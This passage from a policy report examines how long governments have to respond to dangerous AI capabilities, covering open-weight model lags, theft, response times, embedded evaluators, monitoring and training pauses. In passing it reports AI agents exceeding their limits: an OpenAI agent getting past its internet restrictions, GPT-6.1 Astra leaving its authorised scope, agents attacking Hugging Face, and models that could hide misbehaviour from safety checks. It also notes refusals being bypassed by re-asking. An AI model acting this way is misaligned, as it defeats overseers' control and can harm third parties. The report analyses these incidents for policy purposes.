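Automated research could shorten or lengthen the lag. If it makes algorithms improve ten times faster and everyone learns the new methods, the lag shrinks to a tenth. But leading developers now publish few of their methods, and Pilz and colleagues note that a company with AI systems that do research well could use them to extend its lead.

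In the hypothetical case, the government needs six months to respond, and at a doubling time of 4.7 months it has 8.1 months to spare before the first model reaches the dangerous level. If that model's developer keeps it away from attackers, a lag of four to seven months would raise this margin to between 12.1 and 15.1 months. With progress ten times faster and the same lag, the response would come between 0.6 months late and 2.4 months early. If the lag also became ten times shorter, the response would be about four months late.

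The largest developers may not always be the first to build a dangerous capability, particularly in biology. Training the protein model AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, a language model from the same year. So a small laboratory could build a dangerous biological design tool before any large company had seen the capability and warned the government.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

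Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The average gap was 8 points on its index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the four-month figure may understate the gap.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones at hacking, using 70 short tasks and the institute's simulated networks, including The Last Ones.

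| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also made no special effort to maximise the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

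The open-weight models were easier to misuse than the closed ones they matched. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times. V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, on tasks that both models always solved.

Later results are mixed. British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder. In August, Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, said that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws. Z.ai had trained the model specifically for this by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on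 its index of hacking skills. A company that concentrates on one dangerous skill may catch up in that skill much sooner than in hacking as a whole.

These lags aren't enough to predict when an open-weight model will match Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave it to partners on April 7, 2026, so a lag of six to seven months would mean a match in October or early November. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so if open-weight developers stay on the old trend, they will match it in May or June 2027. AISI also warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps.

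### Theft

Someone who steals a model's parameters doesn't have to wait for algorithms to improve. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who might try. They could steal the parameters while the model is still used only internally, before the government knows the model exists.

Barnett puts the top open-weight models at around one terabyte. If a closed model is about as large, copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. A thief could spread the transfer over weeks to avoid notice. Training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few, so a group that could not have trained the model could still use the stolen parameters.

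Theft therefore makes the four-to-seven-month lag an unreliable basis for planning. A government can expect that much time only if the developer's security holds.

### How long do responses take?

Some responses are much faster than others.

| Response | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict a model under existing powers | US order on Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Less than a day from order to shutdown |
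| Write patches | 423 security fixes for the Firefox browser, April 2026 | 1 month |
| Install a patch | Windows flaw used in the WannaCry attack, 2017 | More than 59 days for many organisations |
| Pass a state law | California's SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | 12 months |
| Develop a vaccine | COVID-19, from published genome to US authorisation | 11 months |
| Develop and distribute a vaccine | COVID-19, from published genome to a first dose for half of US adults | 15 months |
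| Pass a law for the European Union | AI Act, from proposal to duties for general-purpose models | 51 months |

Only the first two clearly fit within a lag of four to seven months. Installing patches can fit too, if organisations make it a priority.

AI has already made writing patches much faster. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in the month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla writes in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

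But a patch protects only people who install it, and it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect users who are slow to update, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). This secrecy helps less now that AI can work out the flaw from the patch itself. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working attacks from eight. It also built working attacks from eight of 21 patches for the core of Windows, without seeing the source code.

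Developers of open-source software often publish a fix in the code before users receive the update, and attackers don't need Mythos Preview to exploit the flaw in the meantime. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks worked after a person clicked once.

Installing patches is therefore the slow part of the response in cybersecurity, as it was before AI. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry on March 14, 2017. The attack came 59 days later and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The blogger jyn argues that in 2026 AI can find and fix flaws quickly, but that deploying the fixes is still hard.

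Medical defenses take longer to develop than software fixes, and an early warning helps less. A company with early access to a model can find and fix specific flaws in its own software. Officials who learn that a model could help design a pathogen still don't know which pathogen to prepare for, so vaccine developers can't start until an outbreak reveals it. COVID-19 vaccine development was unusually quick, and it built on years of research into related viruses.

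Laws can take longer than the table suggests, because earlier attempts may fail. California's governor vetoed a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The state did not have an AI safety law in force until almost two years after that bill was introduced.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The fastest response in the table came from the US Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an export control order on June 12, 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), the order went out at 5:21 p.m. and required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models the same day.

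Executive Order 14409, which the president had signed ten days earlier, did not require a licence for new models, but the Commerce Department got a similar result with a power it already had.

The evidence was a report that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government attributed the report to a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and said the order was based on a misunderstanding.

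In the last week of June, the government allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026). Neither side explained what had changed technically. Fable 5 became available to the public again, but Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted American organisations.

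The case shows that a government can stop the use of a model within hours if one company under its jurisdiction runs the model on its own servers. An export order can't do this for an open-weight model, because people already have copies. Export rules are also poorly suited to the problem because they concern foreigners, while an American criminal could have exploited the same flaw.

Without the technical details, outsiders can't judge whether the order was justified. Stopping access for 18 days may have prevented harm if the flaw gave attackers serious help, but if Anthropic was right, the government took a popular product away from customers around the world over a misunderstanding. Other governments therefore can't learn much from the case about how strong the evidence should be before they order a similar stop.

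Critics argued that the shutdown gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. If they were four to seven months behind, the 18-day shutdown equaled 8% to 15% of that lag. But the order stopped people from using the models and isn't known to have stopped Anthropic from developing new ones, so it probably reduced the company's revenue more than its technical lead.

The government soon intervened again. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 later in June, it limited access to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company said this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default".

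### What can governments agree on in time?

The American government could switch off Fable 5, but it can't do the same to GLM-5.3. When Z.ai warned about that model's hacking skills in August, it delayed publishing the parameters by two weeks and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Two weeks is long enough to test some important software, but much too short for every hospital to install the resulting patches. Z.ai also chose the delay itself. The new American framework for testing models reportedly doesn't cover open-source ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

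Dealing with other countries' models requires cooperation. In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. The channel could shorten the detection lag if one government is willing to tell the other about an incident before having all the facts. It would help less with detecting dangerous capabilities, because a government that learns its own companies have a powerful new hacking model may prefer to keep it secret.

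Communication channels can be quick to set up. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and it was working by the end of August. Verification takes far longer. The two countries began talks on START, a treaty that reduced their long-range nuclear weapons, in 1982, signed it in 1991, and brought it into force in 1994. Even if governments could move ten times faster today, the same process would take 15 months, slightly longer than the whole warning in the hypothetical case at a doubling time of 4.7 months.

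Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites START as evidence that rivals can accept intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. But he argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they agree to do so. His paper examines a system in which states ban training runs above a certain size and monitor the large data centres where such runs take place. The paper lists 15 developments that could make this system harder or impossible to maintain, and classifies each by how easily governments could reverse it.

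| Reversibility | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 4 | States refuse inspections, AI companies gain political influence |
| Difficult | 6 | AI chips spread to places that nobody monitors, society becomes dependent on AI |
| Almost impossible | 5 | Algorithms become more efficient, a developer trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model |

The classification is Barnett's judgement, not a measurement. His best-supported claim is that a state can't prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy of a model, because developers make many copies during ordinary training and software is easy to copy. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to monitor how people use much smaller groups of chips, which is far harder than monitoring large training runs.

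If governments wait for a clear sign of danger, and that sign is a finished model with the dangerous capability, an agreement not to train such models comes too late. Barnett adds that nobody knows where these points of no return lie, and he recommends acting early.

His argument is less convincing for capabilities that defenders can respond to. The paper uses "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, for models that could help build a dangerous successor as well as those that could cause catastrophic harm themselves. A model that finds many software flaws can't be untrained either, but people can fix the flaws, so an irreversible release may cause only limited harm.

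### Acting early or waiting for better evidence

Barnett's advice is one answer to the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. AI capabilities can change faster than researchers can collect evidence about their risks, so governments have to choose between acting on weak evidence and possibly acting too late.

Acting now is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability that the danger is real, is greater than the cost of acting. For example, if a measure costs $1 billion and could prevent $50 billion in harm, officials should act even if they think the chance that the danger is real is just over 2%.

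Governments may do better to wait if a study could tell them whether a capability is dangerous. In the hypothetical case, the margin is the longest they can wait before starting their six-month response. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, they could spend up to 8.1 months collecting evidence. At a doubling time of 2 months, they would have to start at the first sign. If progress is faster still, they must either act before the first sign or accept that the response will be late. Faster progress therefore removes the option of waiting for better evidence, whatever the costs of acting or waiting.

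The formula is easy to misuse. Nobody knows p or H for most dangerous capabilities, and someone who assumes a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any measure. The formula also leaves out how one decision affects the next. After several false alarms, companies might stop reporting alarming results and officials might stop taking them seriously.

Governments can limit the harm from a mistake by choosing measures they can undo. The Fable 5 order rested on disputed evidence, but it lasted only 18 days. A new law is much harder to reverse. The same applies to developers. Z.ai could have extended its two-week delay if testing had gone badly, but it can't take back parameters it has published. When the evidence is weak, this favours delaying a release, although a long delay would deny people the benefits of open-weight models, such as private use and independent research.

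### Does slow adoption leave more time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think society has much more time than these calculations suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because adoption depends on how fast people and institutions change. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because they had to reorganise their buildings and work around it. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill people, such as in medicine.

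On this view, a sudden jump in what models can do doesn't cause a sudden jump in their effects, so governments can watch those effects develop and respond to them. They don't have to act on every alarming test result.

The history of other technologies supports this argument for the economy as a whole. Whether it also applies to misuse depends on how quickly attackers adopt AI compared with defenders.

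Cybercriminals can download a model and use it the same day, without a regulator's approval or a new factory. Turning a published software fix into an attack costs about as much as a cheap laptop. Slow adoption is mostly a problem for defenders. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI risk management group, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot.

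Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI also helps defenders, because software makers can search their own code for flaws before attackers do. Mozilla's record in April supports their claim. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, likewise argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Papadatos calls this argument overstated.

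Both companies employ experts who can adopt a new tool within weeks. An organisation with old equipment and no security team can't do the same, even if someone else has already written the patches, so for cyberattacks, slow adoption gives the least time to the organisations that need it most. Some parts of crime are also slow. A ransomware gang still has to choose its victims, negotiate with them and launder the money, which could limit how much crime grows but wouldn't stop a group that only wanted to cause damage.

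The argument is stronger for biological weapons, because attackers face delays too. They have to obtain materials, find a laboratory and learn to work in it. Few novices in the 2025 trial completed all the core laboratory tasks, even with AI.

But defence is also slow, and an advantage in AI may not make up for the delay. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. If an attack succeeded, people might have to wait a year or more for a vaccine.

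The slow-adoption argument is also about what most people and organisations do. A new technology affects the economy only when millions of people use it, but a single group could start a pandemic. The time a typical user takes to adopt AI is a poor guide to how long the most determined user would take. A team of trained biologists, for example, would face much less of the delay that held back the novices.

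## What would give governments more time?

A government can gain time by recognising an earlier sign of danger, learning of the sign sooner, responding faster, or slowing the growth of the capability. In the hypothetical case, the danger arrives three doublings after the first sign, and the government needs six months to learn of the sign and respond. Suppose each step takes three months. The table shows how many spare months each kind of measure would leave the government. A negative number means the response comes too late.

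| Change | Doubling time of 4.7 months | 2 months | 0.47 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 0 | −4.6 |
| Earlier sign: officials act on 2.5-hour hacking tasks instead of 5-hour ones | 12.8 | 2.0 | −4.1 |
| Detection lag falls from three months to half a month | 10.6 | 2.5 | −2.1 |
| Response time falls from three months to one | 10.1 | 2.0 | −2.6 |
| Capability grows half as fast | 22.2 | 6.0 | −3.2 |
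| Earlier sign, shorter lag and faster response together | 17.3 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| All four | 36.1 | 14.5 | 2.3 |

At today's pace, halving the speed of growth gives governments about 14 more months, by far the largest gain of any option. That gain shrinks as progress speeds up, because slower growth lengthens the warning only in proportion. When progress is ten times faster and the warning lasts six weeks, halving the speed adds only six weeks. A shorter detection lag saves two and a half months at any speed. If governments relied on slowing growth alone, they would have to cut the fastest pace by more than three-quarters to respond in time.

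The sizes of these improvements are invented, and some are much easier to achieve than others.

### Earlier signs from inside the companies

If automated research speeds up AI progress, the first signs will probably appear in how AI companies do their research, before any model has a new dangerous skill. Chan and colleagues therefore want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors. These would include the share of research contributions that AI produces, how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how a company divides its spending between staff, experiments and using AI to do research. If the reports showed research speeding up, officials could test models more often and start preparing a response.

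Companies could report the confidential measures proposed in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* as industry-wide totals. Chan and colleagues warn against relying on any single measure. For example, AI making more high-stakes research decisions may be harmless, but it would be worrying if staff were also finding more defects in the AI's work.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants companies to publish a similar list of indicators but opposes requiring them to by law. It points out that in 2020 OpenAI published detailed information about how it built GPT-3, and that in 2022 Google published detailed research on how computing power affects performance. IFP would limit legal mandates to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how a model should behave.

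IFP describes two bills in Congress that would fill some of the gaps in current reporting laws. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require companies to report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. This comes close to requiring companies to report a capability before it causes harm. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would send the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, summaries of internal risks like those the states receive.

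One objection is that a legal duty to share information could lead companies to share less. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. Participants with government experience said that AI companies were fairly willing to share information informally. A strict mandate could give company lawyers more say over what officials see. It could also write into law a list of indicators that soon becomes outdated. The report suggests giving detailed information to the government and more general information to the public, and using informal requests where they work.

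Informal sharing is faster to set up, but it lets the company decide what officials see. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's published study on the grounds that it could help rival developers. That reason would not apply to a confidential report to a government that could keep the evidence secret.

### Would the indicators settle the argument?

The CSET workshop brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants with strong views fell roughly into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off earlier. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the disagreement, because each group could explain away evidence against its view.

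For example, models at the time struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could treat this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that developers would soon improve. If AI took over a growing share of research tasks, those who expected fast progress would see acceleration, while those who expected slow progress would say that AI was taking the easy tasks first and would soon run out of them.

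Some of the most useful evidence may also come too late. The report ranks research tasks by level, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, having ideas and, at the top, setting a strategy. Signs that AI can do the top-level tasks may not appear until shortly before it can do everything. Company data on hiring or spending has a similar problem because it shows what has already happened.

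METR's study of Anthropic partly tested this conclusion. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the study convinced some experts that such acceleration was closer than they had thought. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself.) In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly because he had already expected the acceleration.

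The study couldn't show whether the speed-up would keep growing or level off, and its size is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

CSET's conclusion therefore still holds for the long-term dispute, but governments can use the indicators without settling it. In the hypothetical case, a speed-up of about 2.4 times uses up the government's margin whether or not progress levels off afterwards, so officials most need to know the current doubling time.

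Governments can't get more time from public data alone. IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent testing showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. The researcher Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that the acceleration is visible only if one counts unreleased models. METR's data included three such models, which Anthropic had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Toner and colleagues list the gap between a company's internal and released models among the easiest indicators to collect.

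### A threshold without a margin

Indicators are more useful if someone has decided in advance what to do when they reach a certain level. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is an example. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches it when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automated research is a plausible cause.

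Rodriguez explains that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring its own AI development closely, by the time it reaches the threshold. In August 2026, the company said it had not reached the threshold. In early November, it said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

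A lower threshold would have given the company more notice. In late September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz. A threshold of 1.5 times would therefore have required action about six weeks before the S-1 warning that the actual threshold was close.

The drawback is false alarms. METR's estimates go as low as 1.1 times, so a company could cross a threshold of 1.5 on one analysis and fall well short of it on another. One solution is to attach less demanding measures, such as monthly tests and a call to the government, to the lower threshold and reserve more demanding ones for the higher. IFP wants CAISI to work with companies and outside testers to develop such thresholds, each tied to an action.

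### Testing before staff use a model

A company's staff may use a model for one to four months, and probably longer, before its release. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require an independent body to test a model before internal use begins. In principle, this would remove most of that delay.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people who control them, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late. It points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a model is still in internal use, and depend partly on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

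The results of a single test before internal use would soon go out of date, because the company could keep training the model. The test might also delay research while staff waited for outside evaluators to finish. Both problems would be smaller if the evaluators already worked inside the company and could follow the model as it changed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Besides nuclear inspectors, Chan and colleagues cite the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American banks, as a model for evaluators inside AI companies.

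In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give METR "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16.

| Company | Evaluator | Work | Known terms |
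|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments | METR publishes the results |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Embedded evaluation, led by its AI business, Faculty | Anthropic pays for the work |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Evaluation | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
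| OpenAI | Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, on site |
| OpenAI | METR | Two assessments of model behaviour and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the four assignments at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the lengths of two of them.

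All four assignments at OpenAI are mainly about whether models obey their developers and whether the company would notice if they didn't. They might still reveal a new hacking or weapons skill, but that isn't their purpose. SecureBio's work for Anthropic seems closer to a search for such skills, since SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

Critics say OpenAI has given much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, its staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

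OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations and is glad that OpenAI started the work without being forced to, but says the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

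Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators would find it harder to learn about problems.

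Payment is another difficulty. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess, but Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, which protects their independence but limits the work to what donors will pay for.

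Apollo Research can publish the limits of its access, and METR was able to say that Anthropic had removed important evidence from its report. These disclosures show readers roughly how much they are taking on trust. Still, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on company decisions.

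Embedded evaluators shorten a government's detection lag only if they can tell officials about a dangerous capability immediately. Published reports are slower, as METR's 11-week study of Anthropic shows. IFP proposes placing CAISI staff inside the companies, so that the government would learn of a result as soon as the companies did. It wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its current budget. But if CAISI were under political pressure, it could pass that pressure on to the companies, and developers might tell government staff less than they would tell a nonprofit.

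### What the White House accord adds

In September, President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord that extends the idea of outside evaluation to Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

The accord also gives Anthropic and OpenAI a public commitment to fulfill, and ITPro quotes OpenAI saying that its new assessments support its commitments under the accord. But as Tom's Guide points out, the companies still largely control what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

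The accord could even lower expectations. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its programme as fulfilling the accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. A company can choose an auditor who checks its controls once a year and truthfully say that it has fulfilled the accord.

In the hypothetical case, the accord might shorten the detection lag if auditors found dangerous capabilities and reported them quickly. It does not speed up the government's response. Trump is also unlikely to use the accord to slow the companies down, since he praised them for "tremendous self-policing".

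### Automated tests and watching from outside

A developer could run the same automated tests on every new version of a model and send the results to the government each week. If hacking ability doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow by about 3% between weekly tests. At ten times that pace, it would grow by about 40%, which is still manageable.

AI can help with this work. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues point out that a company can monitor AI systems continuously, in ways that would be impractical or unacceptable with human employees, and that these systems leave detailed logs. Automated tools could read far more of these logs than people can.

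Automated researchers produce far more work to check, and their mistakes may be harder for people to spot. A monitoring model may share the weaknesses of the model it checks. Weekly testing is most promising for detecting hacking capabilities, because automated tests can't replace laboratory trials in biology.

Governments could also monitor AI development without the developers' cooperation. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors have large amounts of computing power and how they use it. The agencies could intercept communications, recruit informants, trace chip sales, and use satellite images and infrared sensors to look for large data centres. Toner and colleagues suggest using intelligence to learn about automated research at foreign companies that don't share information voluntarily.

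Counting chips doesn't depend on a company's cooperation, but it is a poor way to measure what a model can do. METR found that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, so an agency that only counted chips would have missed it. Agencies could still use chip counts to identify which organisations can run automated research on a large scale, then look more closely at those.

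### Preparing the response in advance

Governments can respond faster if officials have already made most of the decisions. Toner and colleagues recommend "break-glass plans" for a rapid improvement in capabilities. Chan and colleagues want emergency plans for crises such as widespread job losses, international instability or loss of control over AI. They also suggest war games to practise for an intelligence explosion.

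According to IFP, the American government and the leading companies have not agreed on any guidelines for such an event. IFP wants CAISI to write some, including plans for moving researchers and computing power to other work while keeping the companies in business. A plan written now may not fit the crisis that occurs, but IFP responds that nobody would have to follow the guidelines exactly, because most of their value would come from working through the problem beforehand.

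A plan is little use if officials lack the authority to carry it out. Legislators could pass a law now that lets a named agency take certain steps once a threshold is crossed, so that the years of drafting and negotiation come before the first sign of a dangerous capability. Chan and colleagues raise the option of governments working out with data centre operators how to pause specific automated research while everything else in the building keeps running.

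The US government already has some powers it can use. The Commerce Department stopped the use of Claude Fable 5 within a day under export control law, and Toner and colleagues note that the government could use the Defense Production Act to make companies share information privately. A government without a suitable power may have to go to court. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face attack, over what its attorney general described as 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

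Advance powers are easy to abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly written law to slow down every AI company except the one it favours. They suggest giving other branches of government AI tools to monitor the executive, and ensuring that citizens and civil society can detect and challenge misuse. Legislators could also limit the risk by listing the permitted measures, applying the same threshold to every company, and making the powers expire unless renewed.

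Officials might use AI themselves to read company reports, compare test results and draft orders. Chan and colleagues want governments to find safe ways to use AI in policymaking. In the hypothetical case, if AI cut the response time from three months to one, the government would gain two months. But analysis and drafting may take up only part of those three months, since officials still have to consult other agencies and take responsibility for a decision. They might also depend on a model from the company they are investigating.

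### Does AI speed up defence as much as attack?

Better defences raise the level at which a capability becomes dangerous, which gives governments a longer warning. Governments with better defences may therefore need less of the other measures that gain time. This argument is most convincing for finding and fixing software flaws. IFP argues that if important systems had been highly secure and defenders had been able to patch them rapidly, the arrival of Claude Mythos need not have led the government to restrict its use.

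Building those defences takes time. "Operation Patchlight", a three-year proposal that IFP supports, would give defenders AI security tools and free computing power to fix flaws in open-source software. IFP estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Mythos widely by the end of 2026, which left about four months to prepare. The programme could protect the most important software first, but much of the work would come too late for that model.

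The claim is weaker for biology, where manufacturing slows down defenders. IFP adds that attackers tend to lack information and practical knowledge, which AI may be able to supply. It therefore recommends measures that would already be in place when a threat appeared:

- **Screening:** companies that make DNA to order would have to check their customers and what they are buying.
- **Early warning:** the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would spend $80 million a year on looking for new pathogens in wastewater, travellers and patients.
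- **Supplies:** the government would stockpile respirators and medicines, and pay for factories to stay ready to make more.

Such measures are useful against natural outbreaks too, so the money isn't wasted if AI never helps anyone build a weapon.

Safety research may also fall behind. Chan and colleagues argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automated researchers may improve capabilities more easily than safety, because safety is harder to measure. For example, a model that hides its misbehaviour can make a safety method look successful. But AI could gain some defensive skills before dangerous ones. If it learned to forecast when and how people might attack before it could help them make weapons, governments would be better prepared at every later stage.

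### Slowing down

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, but did not specify when to use it. IFP points out that they did not specifically justify the letter's claims, and that many different policies could fit their request.

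IFP suggests a more specific version, in which experts would first decide which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that research to safety work, stronger defences or wider use of existing AI. Chan and colleagues mention the more direct option of limiting how much capabilities can increase in a given period.

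Amodei went further in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to embedded evaluators. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call for a slowdown, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to The Indian Express.

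In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, and held back its largest planned run until August 28. In September, after an agent got past its internet restrictions, the company said it would pause most other training and use of its most capable models with tools until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

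A two-week pause that stopped all progress would prevent about 7% growth in hacking ability if that ability doubles every 4.7 months, and almost a full doubling if it grows ten times as fast. In either case, governments would get only two more weeks of warning, and only if no other company was about to reach the same level. OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its training, so it probably added less than two weeks.

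Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra keeps the model from attackers but doesn't prevent any capability from emerging, because the model already exists. Shelving it gives defenders time if the government knows what the model can do and OpenAI can prevent its theft.

These decisions show that a leading company will accept some delay when its own systems get out of control. They are weaker evidence that it would accept a delay because a model had become too useful to hackers or terrorists.

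### The case against slowing down

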